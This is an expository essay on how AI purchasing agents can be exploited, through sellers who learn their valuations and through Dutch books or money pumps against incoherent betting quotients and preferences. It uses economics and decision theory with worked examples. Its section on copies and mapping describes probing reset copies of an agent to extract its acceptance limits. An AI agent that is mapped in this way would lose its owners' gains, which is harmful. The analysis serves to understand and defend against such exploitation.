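# Known valuations and incoherence as two ways to exploit an AI agent

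## The question and its basic terms

An AI purchasing agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that searches for goods, negotiates prices and pays on behalf of a person or firm. The parties it trades with can exploit it, as they can any buyer, in at least two ways. A seller who knows the most the agent will pay can charge exactly that amount and keep everything the agent stood to gain. Economists study this as a form of price discrimination. A trader who notices that the agent's bets or preferences conflict can offer it several deals, each of which it accepts, that together leave it poorer whatever happens. Philosophers and decision theorists study this as a "Dutch book" (for bets) or a "money pump" (for preferences).

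Writers on AI safety have paid more attention to conflicting bets and preferences than to prices. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the usual argument. Unless an agent maximises expected utility (roughly, weighs how good each outcome is by how likely it is, and picks the option with the highest total), somebody can offer it a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. Sophisticated systems will probably not fall for such trades, so they will probably behave as expected-utility maximisers. Bales rejects this argument as it stands, but it explains why people see consistency as a protection against exploitation.

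Software gives some reason to doubt that reputation, because it can be copied. A human buyer can hide which offers they would accept, but a seller with a copy of a program can make it a thousand slightly different offers and record the answers. The question is whether it still matters that an agent's choices are consistent once a trading partner knows every offer the agent will accept.

### One agent, one seller

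Suppose a firm sends a purchasing agent to buy a software licence. The agent's valuation is the most it could pay without being worse off, by its own preferences, than if it went without the licence. In this example, that is $100. Its outside option is what it has if it makes no deal with the seller. Here it would keep its money and have no licence, which counts as a gain of zero. If a rival seller offered an equally good licence for $70, the agent's outside option would improve, because it could walk away from the first seller and still come out $30 ahead.

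The licence costs the seller $40 to supply, so a sale creates a surplus of $60, the valuation minus the cost. The price determines only how that surplus is divided. With valuation *v*, cost *c* and price *p*, the buyer gains *v* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *c*, which add up to *v* − *c*. At $70 each side gains $30. At $100 the seller gains the full $60, and the agent neither gains nor loses. Charging each buyer exactly its valuation for each unit is called first-degree price discrimination, and sellers usually can't do it because they don't know those valuations. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, describe a consumer's maximum willingness to pay as the seller's central unknown, because it is the highest price at which the consumer will still buy.

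What an agent could pay without being worse off may differ from what it will agree to pay. Its acceptance rule fixes which offers it takes, and the rule may turn down offers that the valuation would justify taking. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, builds such a rule into a model of automated trade. The buyer's owner chooses a share σ of the estimated value that the agent must keep, and the agent accepts a price only if

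*p* ≤ (1 − σ)*m*,

where *m* is the agent's own estimate of what the good is worth. With *m* at $100 and σ at 0.2, the cap is $80. The agent refuses the licence at $90, although by its own estimate the licence is worth $10 more than that.

### What coherence requires

These definitions do not depend on whether the agent is consistent. Coherence describes how an agent's bets and preferences fit together, with one part for bets and another for preferences.

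The basic quantity for bets is the betting quotient, the price at which an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a stated event happens. If an agent's price is 60 cents for a ticket on the software vendor raising its fees next year, its betting quotient for that event is 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the quotient as the amount the buyer forfeits if the event doesn't happen, divided by the stake. An agent's quotients are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability: none is negative, a certain event gets 1, and the quotients for two incompatible events add up to the quotient for "one or the other".

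Fees will either rise or not rise, so a coherent agent with a betting quotient of 0.6 on a rise must have 0.4 on no rise. Suppose it has 0.5 instead. A trader sells it two tickets, one paying $100 if fees rise and the other paying $100 if they don't. The agent pays $60 for the first and $50 for the second, collects $100 on whichever ticket wins, and loses $10 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. By a theorem of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, one exists exactly when the agent's quotients break the probability axioms. The trader needs no opinion about the vendor's fees, but the agent does have to place the bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that an incoherent agent that declines to bet loses nothing.

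An agent's preferences are coherent if a single utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, can represent them. Bales lists four conditions that together guarantee this for choices under risk:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two prospects, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, the agent will give up B for a gamble on A that risks C, provided the risk is small enough, and will keep B if the risk is large enough.
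- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the agent faces the same chance of getting some third thing instead of either.

Suppose an agent would pay a dollar to swap licence B for licence A, another to swap A for C, and another to swap C for B. Its preferences run in a circle and so violate transitivity. A trader can use a money pump to exploit them, making all three swaps so that the agent ends up with the licence it started with and the trader gains three dollars.

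A coherent agent can have any valuation. It could value the licence at $100 or at $10,000. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that an AI model that passes every test of coherence acts on well-defined beliefs and a well-defined utility function, but both could be terrible.

### Copies and mapping

An offline copy is a separate instance of the agent that somebody can query and reset without the live agent's knowledge. Mapping means estimating the agent's acceptance rule by querying such copies. To map the licence buyer, a seller would start a copy, offer the licence at $90, note the answer, and reset the copy so that it keeps no memory of the exchange. The seller would then try $95 if the copy had accepted or $85 if it had refused, and continue until they found the highest price it accepts. This price is the limit of the acceptance rule, which may differ from the valuation.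 With the $80 cap in place, the seller would find the cap and might never discover that the licence was worth $100 to the buyer.

The nearest thing to mapping on record is the work of Andrews and Sarkar (2026), who had no interest in selling anything. For *Dutch Books for Language Models*, they collected 365,100 forecasts from fifteen language models to see how consistent the stated probabilities were with one another. Their baseline method put each question to a separate session with no access to the other questions or answers, in effect a fresh copy every time. Andrews notes that synthetic choice problems like these and the responses to them are cheap to produce in large numbers, which is seldom true of experiments on people.

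Alavi and Nozari ran an experiment closer to commerce, in which a language model shopped for headphones in a conversation of up to four turns with a seller's agent. Another model then estimated the buyer's willingness to pay from the transcript. The seller's side learned from the live buyer during the sale, not from copies. There appear to be no documented cases of sellers querying copies of a customer's agent beforehand, so mapping is for now a hypothesis about what sellers could do.

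### Three yardsticks for a loss

"Exploited" has at least three meanings here. The agent that pays $100 for the licence and the agent that pays $110 for the two tickets differ on at least one of them, so whether both were exploited, and which fared worse, depends on the meaning used.

In one sense, an agent is exploitable if a series of trades that it would accept leaves it worse off than when it began, whatever happens. Bales uses the word this way, as does most of the literature on Dutch books. The ticket buyer is exploitable in this sense, but the licence buyer is not, because it exchanged $100 in cash for a licence worth $100 to it. Coherent agents are generally safe from this kind of exploitation. No finite set of bets at coherent quotients guarantees a loss, and *Money-Pump Arguments* extends this result to endless series of trade offers, as long as the expected-utility maximiser uses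 foresight.

Another yardstick is a better deal that the agent could have had. By this measure, the licence buyer has lost something, because the seller would have accepted any price down to $40. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one speaker draws this distinction by separating systems that nobody can pump money out of from systems that never pass up free money. His example is a trader who refuses to give one mushroom for one pepper and also refuses to give one pepper for two mushrooms. Nobody can pump money out of this trader, who never trades, but accepting both offers would have brought in a free mushroom.

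Whether the licence buyer counts as exploited depends on which deals it "could have had". In *There are no coherence theorems*, another essay from the same forum, "exploited", "money-pumped" and "Dutch-booked" all mean that the agent picks an option when a better one was available, and somebody else pockets the difference. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) likewise describe the victims of a money pump as giving up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free. The licence buyer fits neither description if the seller makes a single, final offer of $100. The agent could then only buy at $100 or walk away, and it valued those options equally. It lost $60 only by comparison with a price that the seller would have accepted but did not offer.

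The last yardstick is expected value under the true probabilities. Suppose the licence is worth $200 to the firm if a certain project goes ahead and nothing if it does not, and the agent arrives at its $100 by putting the chance at 50 per cent. If the true chance is 30 per cent, the licence is worth $60 on average, and an agent that pays $100 for it loses $40 on average. A coherent agent can still lose money this way. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent, as Andrews and Sarkar point out, and anyone with ordinary knowledge of the stock market could win a lot of money from them. The winner would need that knowledge, whereas the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in a Dutch book or money pump as a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent does.

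The table applies all three yardsticks to the same trades. The better deal for the licence is to buy it at the seller's cost of $40, and the better deal for the tickets is to make no bet.

| Trade | Guaranteed loss against the starting position | Loss against the better deal | Expected loss under the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent agent pays $100 for the licence; the true chance is 50% | $0 | $60 | $0 |
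| Coherent agent pays $100 for the licence; the true chance is 30% | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Incoherent agent pays $110 for the two tickets | $10 | $10 | $10 |

A guaranteed loss appears in every column because it does not depend on what happens or on the probabilities, but a buyer's loss to a well-informed seller appears only where someone compares the price paid with a lower one.

### The argument that coherence stops mattering

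With these terms in place, the case against coherence as a protection for a known agent has four premises:

1. A seller who knows a coherent agent's valuation can take its whole gain from the trade.
2. Incoherence adds little to what that seller can take.
3. Querying copies supplies the knowledge as easily for a coherent agent as for an incoherent one.
4. Coherence gives a known agent no defence.

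The conclusion is that coherence is largely irrelevant to exploitability once somebody has mapped the agent.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines familiar ideas from work on personalised pricing and on Dutch books. The combination is not taken from any published source, so it should not be attributed to any particular author.

In the running example, premise 1 is the claim that the seller can charge $100 and keep all $60. Premise 2 compares the $10 from the tickets with the $60 from the licence. Whether it is true depends on how badly an agent's choices conflict and how often a trader can repeat the trick. Premise 3 is needed because a coherent agent might otherwise stay safe by being harder to read. It would still be true if coherent agents turned out to be easier to read. Premise 4 rules out the reply that a coherent agent has some way to keep its gain that an incoherent one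 lacks. A defender of the premise can grant that a spending cap like the one in Xie's model protects a buyer, and add that an incoherent agent could have the same cap.

"Exploitability" must also keep the same meaning throughout the argument. If it is measured against the starting position, the sale at $100 exploits nobody, while the ticket trade exploits the incoherent agent. Coherence would then matter by definition, and there would be nothing left to test. The conclusion is a serious claim only if a dollar the agent failed to gain counts as a loss equal to a dollar taken from what it already had.

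## How a seller who knows a buyer's valuation takes the whole gain

The claim that a buyer whose valuation is known can lose its whole gain comes from a result in economics. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou sorted a monopolist's price discrimination into three degrees, and economists still use his scheme. Under first-degree discrimination, the seller charges the buyer's full valuation for every unit, which earns the seller the most. Under second-degree discrimination, as Varian restates it in *Price Discrimination* (1987), every buyer faces the same price list, but the price per unit changes with the quantity, as with a bulk discount. Under third-degree discrimination, different groups pay different prices, as with a student discount.

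Pigou expected first-degree price discrimination to be rare. A seller could attempt it by bargaining separately with every customer, but he thought this would involve "enormous cost and trouble" and allow error and bribery of the firm's agents, by which he meant human employees. Monopolists therefore used general rules and published price lists, and discrimination between groups was the form that mattered in practice. A program can quote each customer a separate price for almost nothing, so at least the objection about cost is now weaker.

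### One unit and one offer

A seller who knows that the buyer's valuation is *v* makes a single, final offer at price *p*. The buyer gains *v* − *p* by accepting and nothing by refusing, so the buyer does better to accept any price below *v*. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, call accepting such a price a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the buyer's best response whatever the seller knows or believes. A seller who understands this will ask for slightly less than *v*. In the running example, the seller would charge $99.99 for the software licence, and the purchasing agent would accept, gaining one cent while the seller gained $59.99.

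At exactly $100 the agent is indifferent between buying and not buying. Economists usually assume that an indifferent buyer accepts, so they can treat the seller's best price as $100 rather than $99.99.

The same reasoning applies when the buyer's outside option is better than nothing. If that option is worth *o*, the buyer accepts only when *v* − *p* is at least *o*, so the seller can charge at most *v* − *o*. The rival licence at $70 would thus lower the maximum price from $100 to $70. The seller can take the buyer's whole gain over its outside option, but no more.

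### What knowledge is worth to the seller

The licence example leaves out what the seller would have done without knowing the valuation. Suppose many buyers each want one unit of a good that costs nothing to produce, and their valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

A seller who knows only this spread has to choose one price for everybody. At price *p*, the share of buyers whose valuations are high enough is (100 − *p*)/100, so the average profit per buyer, counting those who don't buy, is

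*p*(100 − *p*)/100.

The seller's average profit per buyer is highest at *p* = 50, where half of the buyers purchase and the seller earns 25 per buyer. Those who purchase have an average valuation of 75, so they gain 25 each, or 12.5 averaged over all buyers. The other half value the good at 25 on average and go without it, although supplying them would cost nothing, so another 12.5 per buyer is lost. The three amounts add up to 50, which is the average valuation and the total possible gain per buyer.

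If the seller now learns every valuation and charges each buyer exactly their own, everybody buys, the seller earns 50 per buyer on average, and the buyers' surplus is 0.

The seller's profit has doubled. Half of the increase, 12.5 per head, is gain that buyers kept before the seller knew their valuations. A buyer with a valuation of 80, for example, used to pay 50 and keep 30, and now keeps nothing. The other 12.5 comes from sales that would not otherwise have happened. A buyer with a valuation of 30 used to go without and now buys at 30, which leaves it no better or worse off.

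If the seller in the licence example knew only that agents' valuations were spread evenly from $0 to $100, its best single price would be $70. An agent with a valuation of $100 would then keep $30, which it loses when the seller knows its valuation and charges $100. The earlier figure of $60 came from comparing the $100 price with the seller's $40 cost, so it includes $30 that the seller would have gained anyway because it has no competitors.

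### Many units and an entry fee

Buyers often want more than one unit, and each extra unit is usually worth less to them than the one before. Suppose a buyer would pay 100 − *q* for the *q*th unit, so that the first is worth about 100 and the eightieth about 20. If each unit costs the seller 20, trading each unit up to the eightieth produces a gain. Treating *q* as continuous, the total gain is the area of a triangle with a base and height of 80, which is 3,200.

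A seller restricted to one price per unit would charge 60. The buyer would take 40 units, the seller would earn 40 on each for a profit of 1,600, and the buyer would keep 800. The remaining 800 of the possible gain would be lost, because the buyer would take 40 fewer units than would maximize the total gain.

A two-part tariff, which combines a fixed fee for the right to buy with a price for each unit, earns the seller more. *A Disneyland Dilemma* (Oi, 1971) introduced it with the example of an amusement park whose owner must decide whether to charge for entry, for the rides, or for both. If all visitors are alike, or if the owner can set a separate entry fee for each one, Oi's answer is to price each ride at what it costs to supply and take the profit from the entry fee.

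In the example, the seller charges 20 per unit plus a fee of 3,200 for the right to buy. At 20 per unit the buyer wants 80 units, which would give it a gain of 3,200 before the fee. With the fee, it pays 1,600 for the units and 3,200 for the right to buy them, a total of 4,800, which is exactly what the 80 units are worth to it. The seller gets the whole gain of 3,200, and the buyer is no better off than if it had bought nothing.

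It may seem odd that a seller with this much power should make no profit on the units themselves. The reason is that a higher unit price shrinks the fee that the buyer will accept. At a unit price *p* the buyer takes 100 − *p* units, and the largest acceptable fee is (100 − *p*)²/2, so the seller's total profit is

(100 − *p*)²/2 + (*p* − 20)(100 − *p*).

The derivative of this expression is 20 − *p*, so profit peaks at a unit price of 20. At a price of 30, the seller earns 700 on 70 units but can charge a fee of only 2,450, for a total of 3,150. This is 50 less than at a price of 20 because the buyer takes ten fewer units, and the gain from trading them is lost. Since the seller keeps the entire gain from trade, it wants that gain to be as large as possible. Pigou had similarly noticed that in many industries, a monopolist who could discriminate perfectly would produce the ideal output.

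The seller could reach the same result without a fee by offering 80 units for 4,800, take it or leave it, or by selling the units one at a time, each at the most the buyer would pay for it. Varian proves that these two methods always raise the same amount. His buyer has a utility function *u*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the quantity of the good and *y* is the money left over. In the single offer, the seller sets the price so that *u* is the same as it would be with no purchase. Selling one unit at a time also keeps *u* at that level, because the buyer pays exactly what each unit is worth to it. After the last unit, the buyer has the same quantity and the same utility as under the single offer, so it must have the same amount of money left.

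### What the seller has to have

The seller's most obvious need is to know the buyer's valuation exactly, because approximate knowledge leaves the buyer some of the gain. Suppose the licence seller knows only that the agent's valuation lies between $90 and $110, with every value equally likely. Asking $90 guarantees a sale and a profit of $50. Asking $91 would add a dollar to that profit but carry a one-in-twenty chance of losing the sale, which lowers the expected profit to $48.45. The seller does best to ask $90, and an agent with a valuation of $100 keeps $10. An uncertain seller leans towards the low end because asking too much costs far more than asking too little.

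With several buyers, the seller must also be able to tell them apart. Suppose there is also a smaller buyer, who would pay 80 − *q* for the *q*th unit. At a unit price of 20, the larger buyer would gain 3,200 and the smaller 1,800, and a seller free to charge each its own fee would collect 5,000. If both buyers must face the same tariff, Oi's method gives a unit price of 30 and a fee of 1,250, the most the smaller buyer will pay. The seller's profit drops to 3,700, and the larger buyer keeps 1,200 because the seller can't charge it a higher fee. Oi thought that a tariff with a separate fee for each customer would be hard to implement and probably illegal.

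Varian lists three conditions for any kind of price discrimination, including the ability to sort buyers and market power. If rivals sell the same licence at close to cost, a seller can't charge $100 for it, however much the seller knows about the agent.

His remaining condition is that buyers cannot resell. In the example with valuations from 0 to 100, a buyer who paid 30 could sell the good for 55 to the buyer the seller wanted to charge 80, and each would come out 25 ahead. Resale would also undermine a two-part tariff, since one customer could pay the fee and then buy for everybody. Services and electricity are hard to resell. For other goods, sellers may forbid resale by contract or sell a different version to buyers who pay less, such as a program's student edition, which has fewer features.

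The seller also has to be able to stick to its single offer. If the agent turns down the licence at $99.99, the seller earns nothing by walking away but may still earn $40 by coming back with an offer of $80. An agent that expects the second offer has a good reason to refuse the first. According to Varian, take-it-or-leave-it offers are uncommon partly because the seller usually has no way to commit itself to breaking off, and it is generally rational to go on bargaining after the buyer refuses. The other reason he gives is that sellers don't know buyers' preferences well enough. Without these two obstacles, he would expect sellers to make take-it-or-leave-it offers, because nothing else earns them as much.

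Mapping an agent would remove only the second of these obstacles. A seller could know exactly the most an agent would pay and still be unable to convince it that an offer is final.

The derivation also assumes that the buyer accepts any offer better than no deal. A buyer bound to a stricter rule, such as the spending cap in Xie's model, can keep part of the gain even when the seller knows its valuation exactly.

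### When the seller knows only part of the truth

Buyers don't always lose as sellers learn more. Suppose eight firms each want one licence, which now costs nothing to supply. Three of them value it at $50 and five at $100. A seller who can't tell them apart would earn $400 by selling to all eight at $50, or $500 by selling to five at $100. The seller therefore charges $100, so the three low-valuation firms go without and the other five gain nothing.

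Now suppose somebody sorts the firms into two groups and tells the seller only which group each firm is in. One group contains the three low-valuation firms and three of the high-valuation ones, and the other contains the remaining two high-valuation firms. In the mixed group the seller earns $300 at either price, because it can sell six licences at $50 or three at $100. Knowing the groups, it can charge $50 in the mixed group and $100 in the other and still make a $500 profit. All eight firms then have a licence, and the three high-valuation firms in the mixed group gain $50 each. If one more high-valuation firm were moved out of the mixed group, the seller would strictly prefer the low price there.

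Bergemann and colleagues generalise this into a complete account of how information can affect a market with a single seller. They start from three limits. The buyers' surplus cannot be negative, because they can refuse to buy. The seller cannot earn less than it would from its best single price, because it can ignore the information. The buyers' surplus and the seller's profit together cannot exceed the total gain from trade. On a graph of buyers' surplus against seller's profit, these limits enclose a triangle. The main theorem is that every point in the triangle can be reached by dividing the buyers into suitable groups and having the seller set the profit-maximising price for each group.

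For the market with valuations spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average outcomes per buyer at the triangle's corners and under a single price are as follows.

| Outcome | Seller's profit | Buyers' surplus | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information, one price of 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Full knowledge of every valuation | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Best division for buyers | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Most wasteful division | 25 | 0 | 25 |

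Under the division that is best for buyers, everybody buys and the seller earns only the 25 it could have earned anyway. The buyers receive the remaining 25 of the 50, twice what they had when the seller knew nothing.

Such a division starts with a group made up of all the buyers with the lowest valuation and a fixed share of the buyers at each higher valuation. The share is chosen so that the seller is indifferent between charging this group the lowest valuation and charging it the old single price. The same step is repeated with the remaining buyers and the next valuation up, until the old single price is reached. Valuations here vary continuously, and Bergemann and colleagues construct a version with infinitely many groups for that case.

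Buyers can't count on this outcome, because someone has to choose the groups for their benefit. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company with data on a large number of consumers. If the company sells the data to producers, it has a reason to sell as much as possible, which brings producers closer to knowing every valuation. If it wants to help consumers, it can release only the grouping that helps them most. Even then, it would have to place buyers with the same valuation in different groups at random, and each buyer would have a reason to misreport its valuation to get into a group with a lower price. A seller that gathers the information itself has no reason to stop at the grouping that is best for buyers, because it earns no more there than it did without the information. With the eight firms, learning every valuation would raise the seller's profit from $500 to $650.

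The benefit to buyers also depends on what is for sale. Bergemann, Heumann and Wang (2026), in *Screening and Segmenting*, study a seller who can adjust quality as well as price, as a streaming service does with its subscription tiers. They find that, under fairly mild conditions, every way of dividing the market harms buyers if demand is elastic enough (if buyers respond strongly enough to price). How elastic demand must be depends on the seller's costs.

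The original theorem needed a small repair. In the 2015 version, the three economists also claimed that any outcome reached with randomised prices could be reached with a "direct" division, in which each group has one definite price and no two groups share a price. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, gives a counterexample. Half of the buyers value a good at 1 and half at 2, and the seller, who earns the same at either price, tosses a coin to choose between them. To reproduce this outcome, a direct division would need two groups with the same mix of buyers but different prices. Under the 2015 definition, groups with the same mix count as one. Labelling each group with its price as well as its mix solves the problem and does not affect the triangle.

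### Testing the first premise

Under the conditions above, the seller can take a coherent agent's whole gain, so the first premise of the case against coherence is correct. Varian's buyer has a single utility function, and the seller calculates the payment that would return the buyer's utility to its level without the purchase. This derivation relies on the buyer's coherence, because an agent with circular preferences might have no single maximum payment.

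Knowing a buyer's valuation lets a seller take the whole gain only under certain conditions, most of which concern the market. The seller must have no close rivals and be able to commit to an offer, and its customers must be unable to resell.

The buyer also never ends up worse off than it would be with its outside option, because in each of these models the seller maximises its profit subject to the buyer being willing to trade. If the purchasing agent needed a new licence every year and valued each one at $100, the seller could charge $100 every year for a decade and collect $600 in profit. By its own preferences, the agent would end the decade exactly as well off as if it had never met the seller.

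## How inconsistent bets and preferences lead to a sure loss

An agent with conflicting betting quotients can end up worse off than it started, unlike the licence buyer that pays its full valuation every year. Suppose an agent has a betting quotient of 0.6 on rain tomorrow and 0.6 on no rain. A trader sells it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

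Quotients that add up to less than 1 also expose an agent to a sure loss. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes a man who is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and 20 per cent confident that it won't. If he sells $1 tickets on both outcomes at those prices, a trader can buy the pair for 80 cents and collect $1. Whenever the two quotients don't add up to 1, the agent can lose the difference on each pair of tickets.

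### The theorem and its converse

De Finetti's result combines two claims. The first, the Dutch book theorem, is that if quotients break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in "Truth and Probability" (1926), and de Finetti developed it in 1937. The second, its converse, is that if the quotients obey the axioms, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the converse to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955.

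The theorem gives a reason to be coherent only because its converse also holds. In a survey of these arguments, the philosopher Alan Hájek points out that people who break any given rule will eventually die, but this is no reason to obey the rule, because people who obey it die too.

The axiom about adding shows the theorem most simply. It requires the quotients for two incompatible events to add up to the quotient for "one or the other". Suppose an agent has a quotient of 0.3 for light rain, 0.2 for heavy rain and 0.6 for rain of either kind. The first two add up to 0.5, so the third is too high. A trader sells the agent a "rain" ticket for 60 cents and buys from it a "light rain" ticket for 30 cents and a "heavy rain" ticket for 20 cents, which leaves the agent 10 cents down. If the day is dry, no ticket pays. If it rains, the agent collects $1 on the "rain" ticket and owes $1 on whichever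 of the other two has won, so it is still 10 cents down. If its quotient for rain had been 0.4, the trader would have reversed all three trades and made the same profit.

The "light rain" and "heavy rain" tickets together pay exactly what the "rain" ticket pays, so the agent has set two different prices for the same payoff. The trader buys from the agent at the lower price and sells to it at the higher. Ramsey thought it absurd that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered".

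The other axioms are simpler. An agent with a quotient of 0.95 on an event that is sure to happen will sell a ticket for 95 cents and then have to pay out $1. An agent with a negative quotient will pay someone to take a ticket that can only bring that person money.

Coherent quotients protect an agent from a sure loss, at least when the number of bets is finite. By the agent's own probabilities, each bet at its quotients has an expected value of zero. If those probabilities obey the axioms, the expected value of several bets together is the sum of their separate expected values, so it is also zero. A set of bets that lost money in every possible outcome would have a negative expected value, so no such set exists. This argument doesn't apply to the agent with 0.6 on rain and 0.6 on no rain, because its probabilities add up to 1.2 and the axioms require them to add up to 1.

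The guarantee covers quotients held at one time. An agent can be coherent at every moment and still lose for certain because of how it changes its mind. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives the example of Fred, a science student waiting for the result of an experiment. He thinks that a positive result has a 20 per cent chance and would make his hypothesis 70 per cent likely. If it comes, however, he will get excited and put the hypothesis at 90 per cent. A bookmaker makes three trades with him:

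- Before the experiment, Fred pays 4p for a ticket worth 20p if the result is positive.
- Also before the experiment, Fred sells for 70p a ticket that pays £1 if the hypothesis is true. They cancel this sale if the result is negative.
- After a positive result, Fred buys the same £1 ticket for 90p.

If the result is negative, Fred loses 4p. If it is positive, he makes 16p on the first ticket but loses 20p by buying at 90p what he sold at 70p, so he again loses 4p overall.

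### What the trader has to know

The trader who sold the two rain tickets did not need a weather forecast. Mahtani pictures the bookmaker with a "credence spreadsheet", which lists every claim the agent has an opinion about and how confident the agent is in each. The bookmaker knows nothing else about the world. If he can use the spreadsheet to design a set of bets that the agent will accept and is bound to lose, the agent is incoherent.

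In Mahtani's own version of the test, the bookie may have other information about the world, but he does not know what the claims mean. He can recognise words such as "not" and "all", but for all he knows "whales" means fish. He could still profit from somebody with a betting quotient of 0.6 on "all whales are mammals" and 0.5 on its denial, since exactly one of the two is true whatever the words mean. Similarly, a trader could sell the two rain tickets in a language he couldn't read, provided he could see that one claim was the negation of the other.

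Mahtani also lets the bookmaker look at the agent's current opinions at any time, but not at its future ones. Suppose an agent starts the morning with a quotient of 0.5 on the cricket being cancelled, and dark clouds raise it to 0.75 by lunchtime. The agent has done nothing wrong, but somebody who knew in the morning what its lunchtime quotient would be could buy a £1 ticket from it for 50p and sell the ticket back at lunchtime for 75p, making 25p whether or not the cricket was cancelled.

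Fred's case is harder to classify because his bookmaker has to know in advance how Fred would react to a positive result. Mahtani leaves open whether a test of coherence should allow the bookmaker that knowledge. A trader with a copy of an AI agent could learn how the agent would react to a result by showing that result to the copy.

The bookmaker may also know more about the agent than the agent does. Mahtani's character Charlotte is 75 per cent confident that London is a capital city, but only 80 per cent sure that her confidence is 75 per cent. The bookmaker gives her 80p for a ticket that pays him £1 if her confidence is exactly 75 per cent. He can see from the spreadsheet that it is, so she is certain to lose 20p. Mahtani denies that this makes Charlotte incoherent, since nobody has to know everything about their own mind. But Charlotte still loses money, which suggests that an agent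 whose choices others can read should be careful about betting on those choices.

### Refusing the package

In the Dutch book against the adding axiom, the agent accepts three bets one at a time, but it need not evaluate them separately. Schwarz observes that if an agent cares about the net outcome of all its transactions, it is unclear why it should make all three. The argument assumes what Hájek calls the package principle, that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of their separate values. This principle often fails. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might happily take either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both, because losing both would mean walking home.

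Defenders of the Dutch book argument, including the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt, reply that the bookmaker is only a dramatic device. They think the real fault is that the agent evaluates the same thing in two different ways, which it does even if it never bets. This reply may successfully defend coherence as a standard of rationality, but it doesn't show that an agent loses money if it refuses the package.

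An agent is easier to exploit if it considers each bet separately. A program that adds up its open positions before each purchase would detect that it was about to pay a total of $1.20 for a guaranteed $1, but one that handles every quotation in a fresh session would not. If an agent must publish betting quotients and accept bets in either direction from an opponent seeking profit, only coherent quotients protect it from a sure loss. A trading program that quotes prices to anyone who asks is in nearly this position.

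### From beliefs to prices

The philosopher Brian Hedden disputes an earlier step in the argument, the step from what an agent believes to what it will pay. He thinks that even an incoherent agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, calculated from its actual credences (degrees of belief). Pettigrew presents the objection and tries to answer it.

For an agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, a $1 rain ticket at price *p* has an expected value of

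0.6(1 − *p*) + 0.6(0 − *p*) = 0.6 − 1.2*p*.

This is positive only if *p* is below 50 cents. The agent will therefore pay at most 50 cents for each ticket, or $1 for the pair, so the Dutch book fails. Hedden also gives an example of incoherent credences that no Dutch book can exploit if the agent follows Hedden's rule.

Pettigrew finds Hedden's rule attractive in some cases. On the usual assumption, someone with a credence of 0.99 in both a claim and its negation would pay £98 for a chance at £100. Under Hedden's rule they would pay at most £50, which seems more sensible for someone equally confident of winning and losing.

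Hedden's rule goes wrong in other cases. Dima and Esther both have a credence of zero in no rain, but Dima has 0.01 in rain and Esther 0.99. Because the rule gives the losing outcome no weight, it tells both of them to pay anything up to the full £100 for a ticket that returns £100 if it rains. Dima could surely refuse to pay £99 because she thinks rain very unlikely. Pettigrew's first reply is therefore that an incoherent agent may follow either method. The agent is then permitted, but not required, to accept a sure loss, and he thinks that is bad enough.

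His other reply does without Dutch books. Hedden's own incoherent agent has a credence of 0.7 in state 1, 0.8 in "state 1 or 2", and zero both in state 3 and in "state 2 or 3". Pettigrew offers it two options with these payoffs:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| B | 74 | 74 | 75 |

Option A pays more than option B in every state. Because A pays the same in states 2 and 3, the agent calculates its expected value as 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6. B pays the same in states 1 and 2, so the agent calculates its expected value as 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 and picks B. If the payoffs are in dollars, a trader could persuade an agent that held A to swap it for B, and would gain at least $2 in any state. The agent would refuse the same swap if the trader described it as a bet that loses $4, $3 or $2, depending on the state.

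Pettigrew proves that agents who follow Hedden's rule are safe from such mistakes only if their credences are coherent ones multiplied by a constant no greater than 1. For example, an agent with credences of 0.3 in rain, 0.2 in no rain and 0.5 in certainties meets this condition, because these are half of the coherent credences 0.6, 0.4 and 1. So Hedden's rule protects incoherent agents from some Dutch books, but it doesn't make most of them safe.

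The dispute doesn't affect the Dutch book theorem, because the theorem concerns the prices at which an agent trades. An agent that pays 60 cents for each of the two rain tickets loses 20 cents, whatever it believes. But a trader who knows only the agent's stated beliefs can't be sure of those prices. An AI model that reports a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of no rain might still refuse to pay more than 50 cents a ticket.

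### Sure gains

An agent that will buy both rain tickets for $1.20 will also sell them for $1.20. If somebody buys them, the agent collects $1.20 and pays out $1, so it is certain to make 20 cents. Hájek uses this symmetry to construct a "Czech Book" argument, which mirrors the Dutch Book argument and concludes that people ought to be incoherent because incoherence opens them to sure gains.

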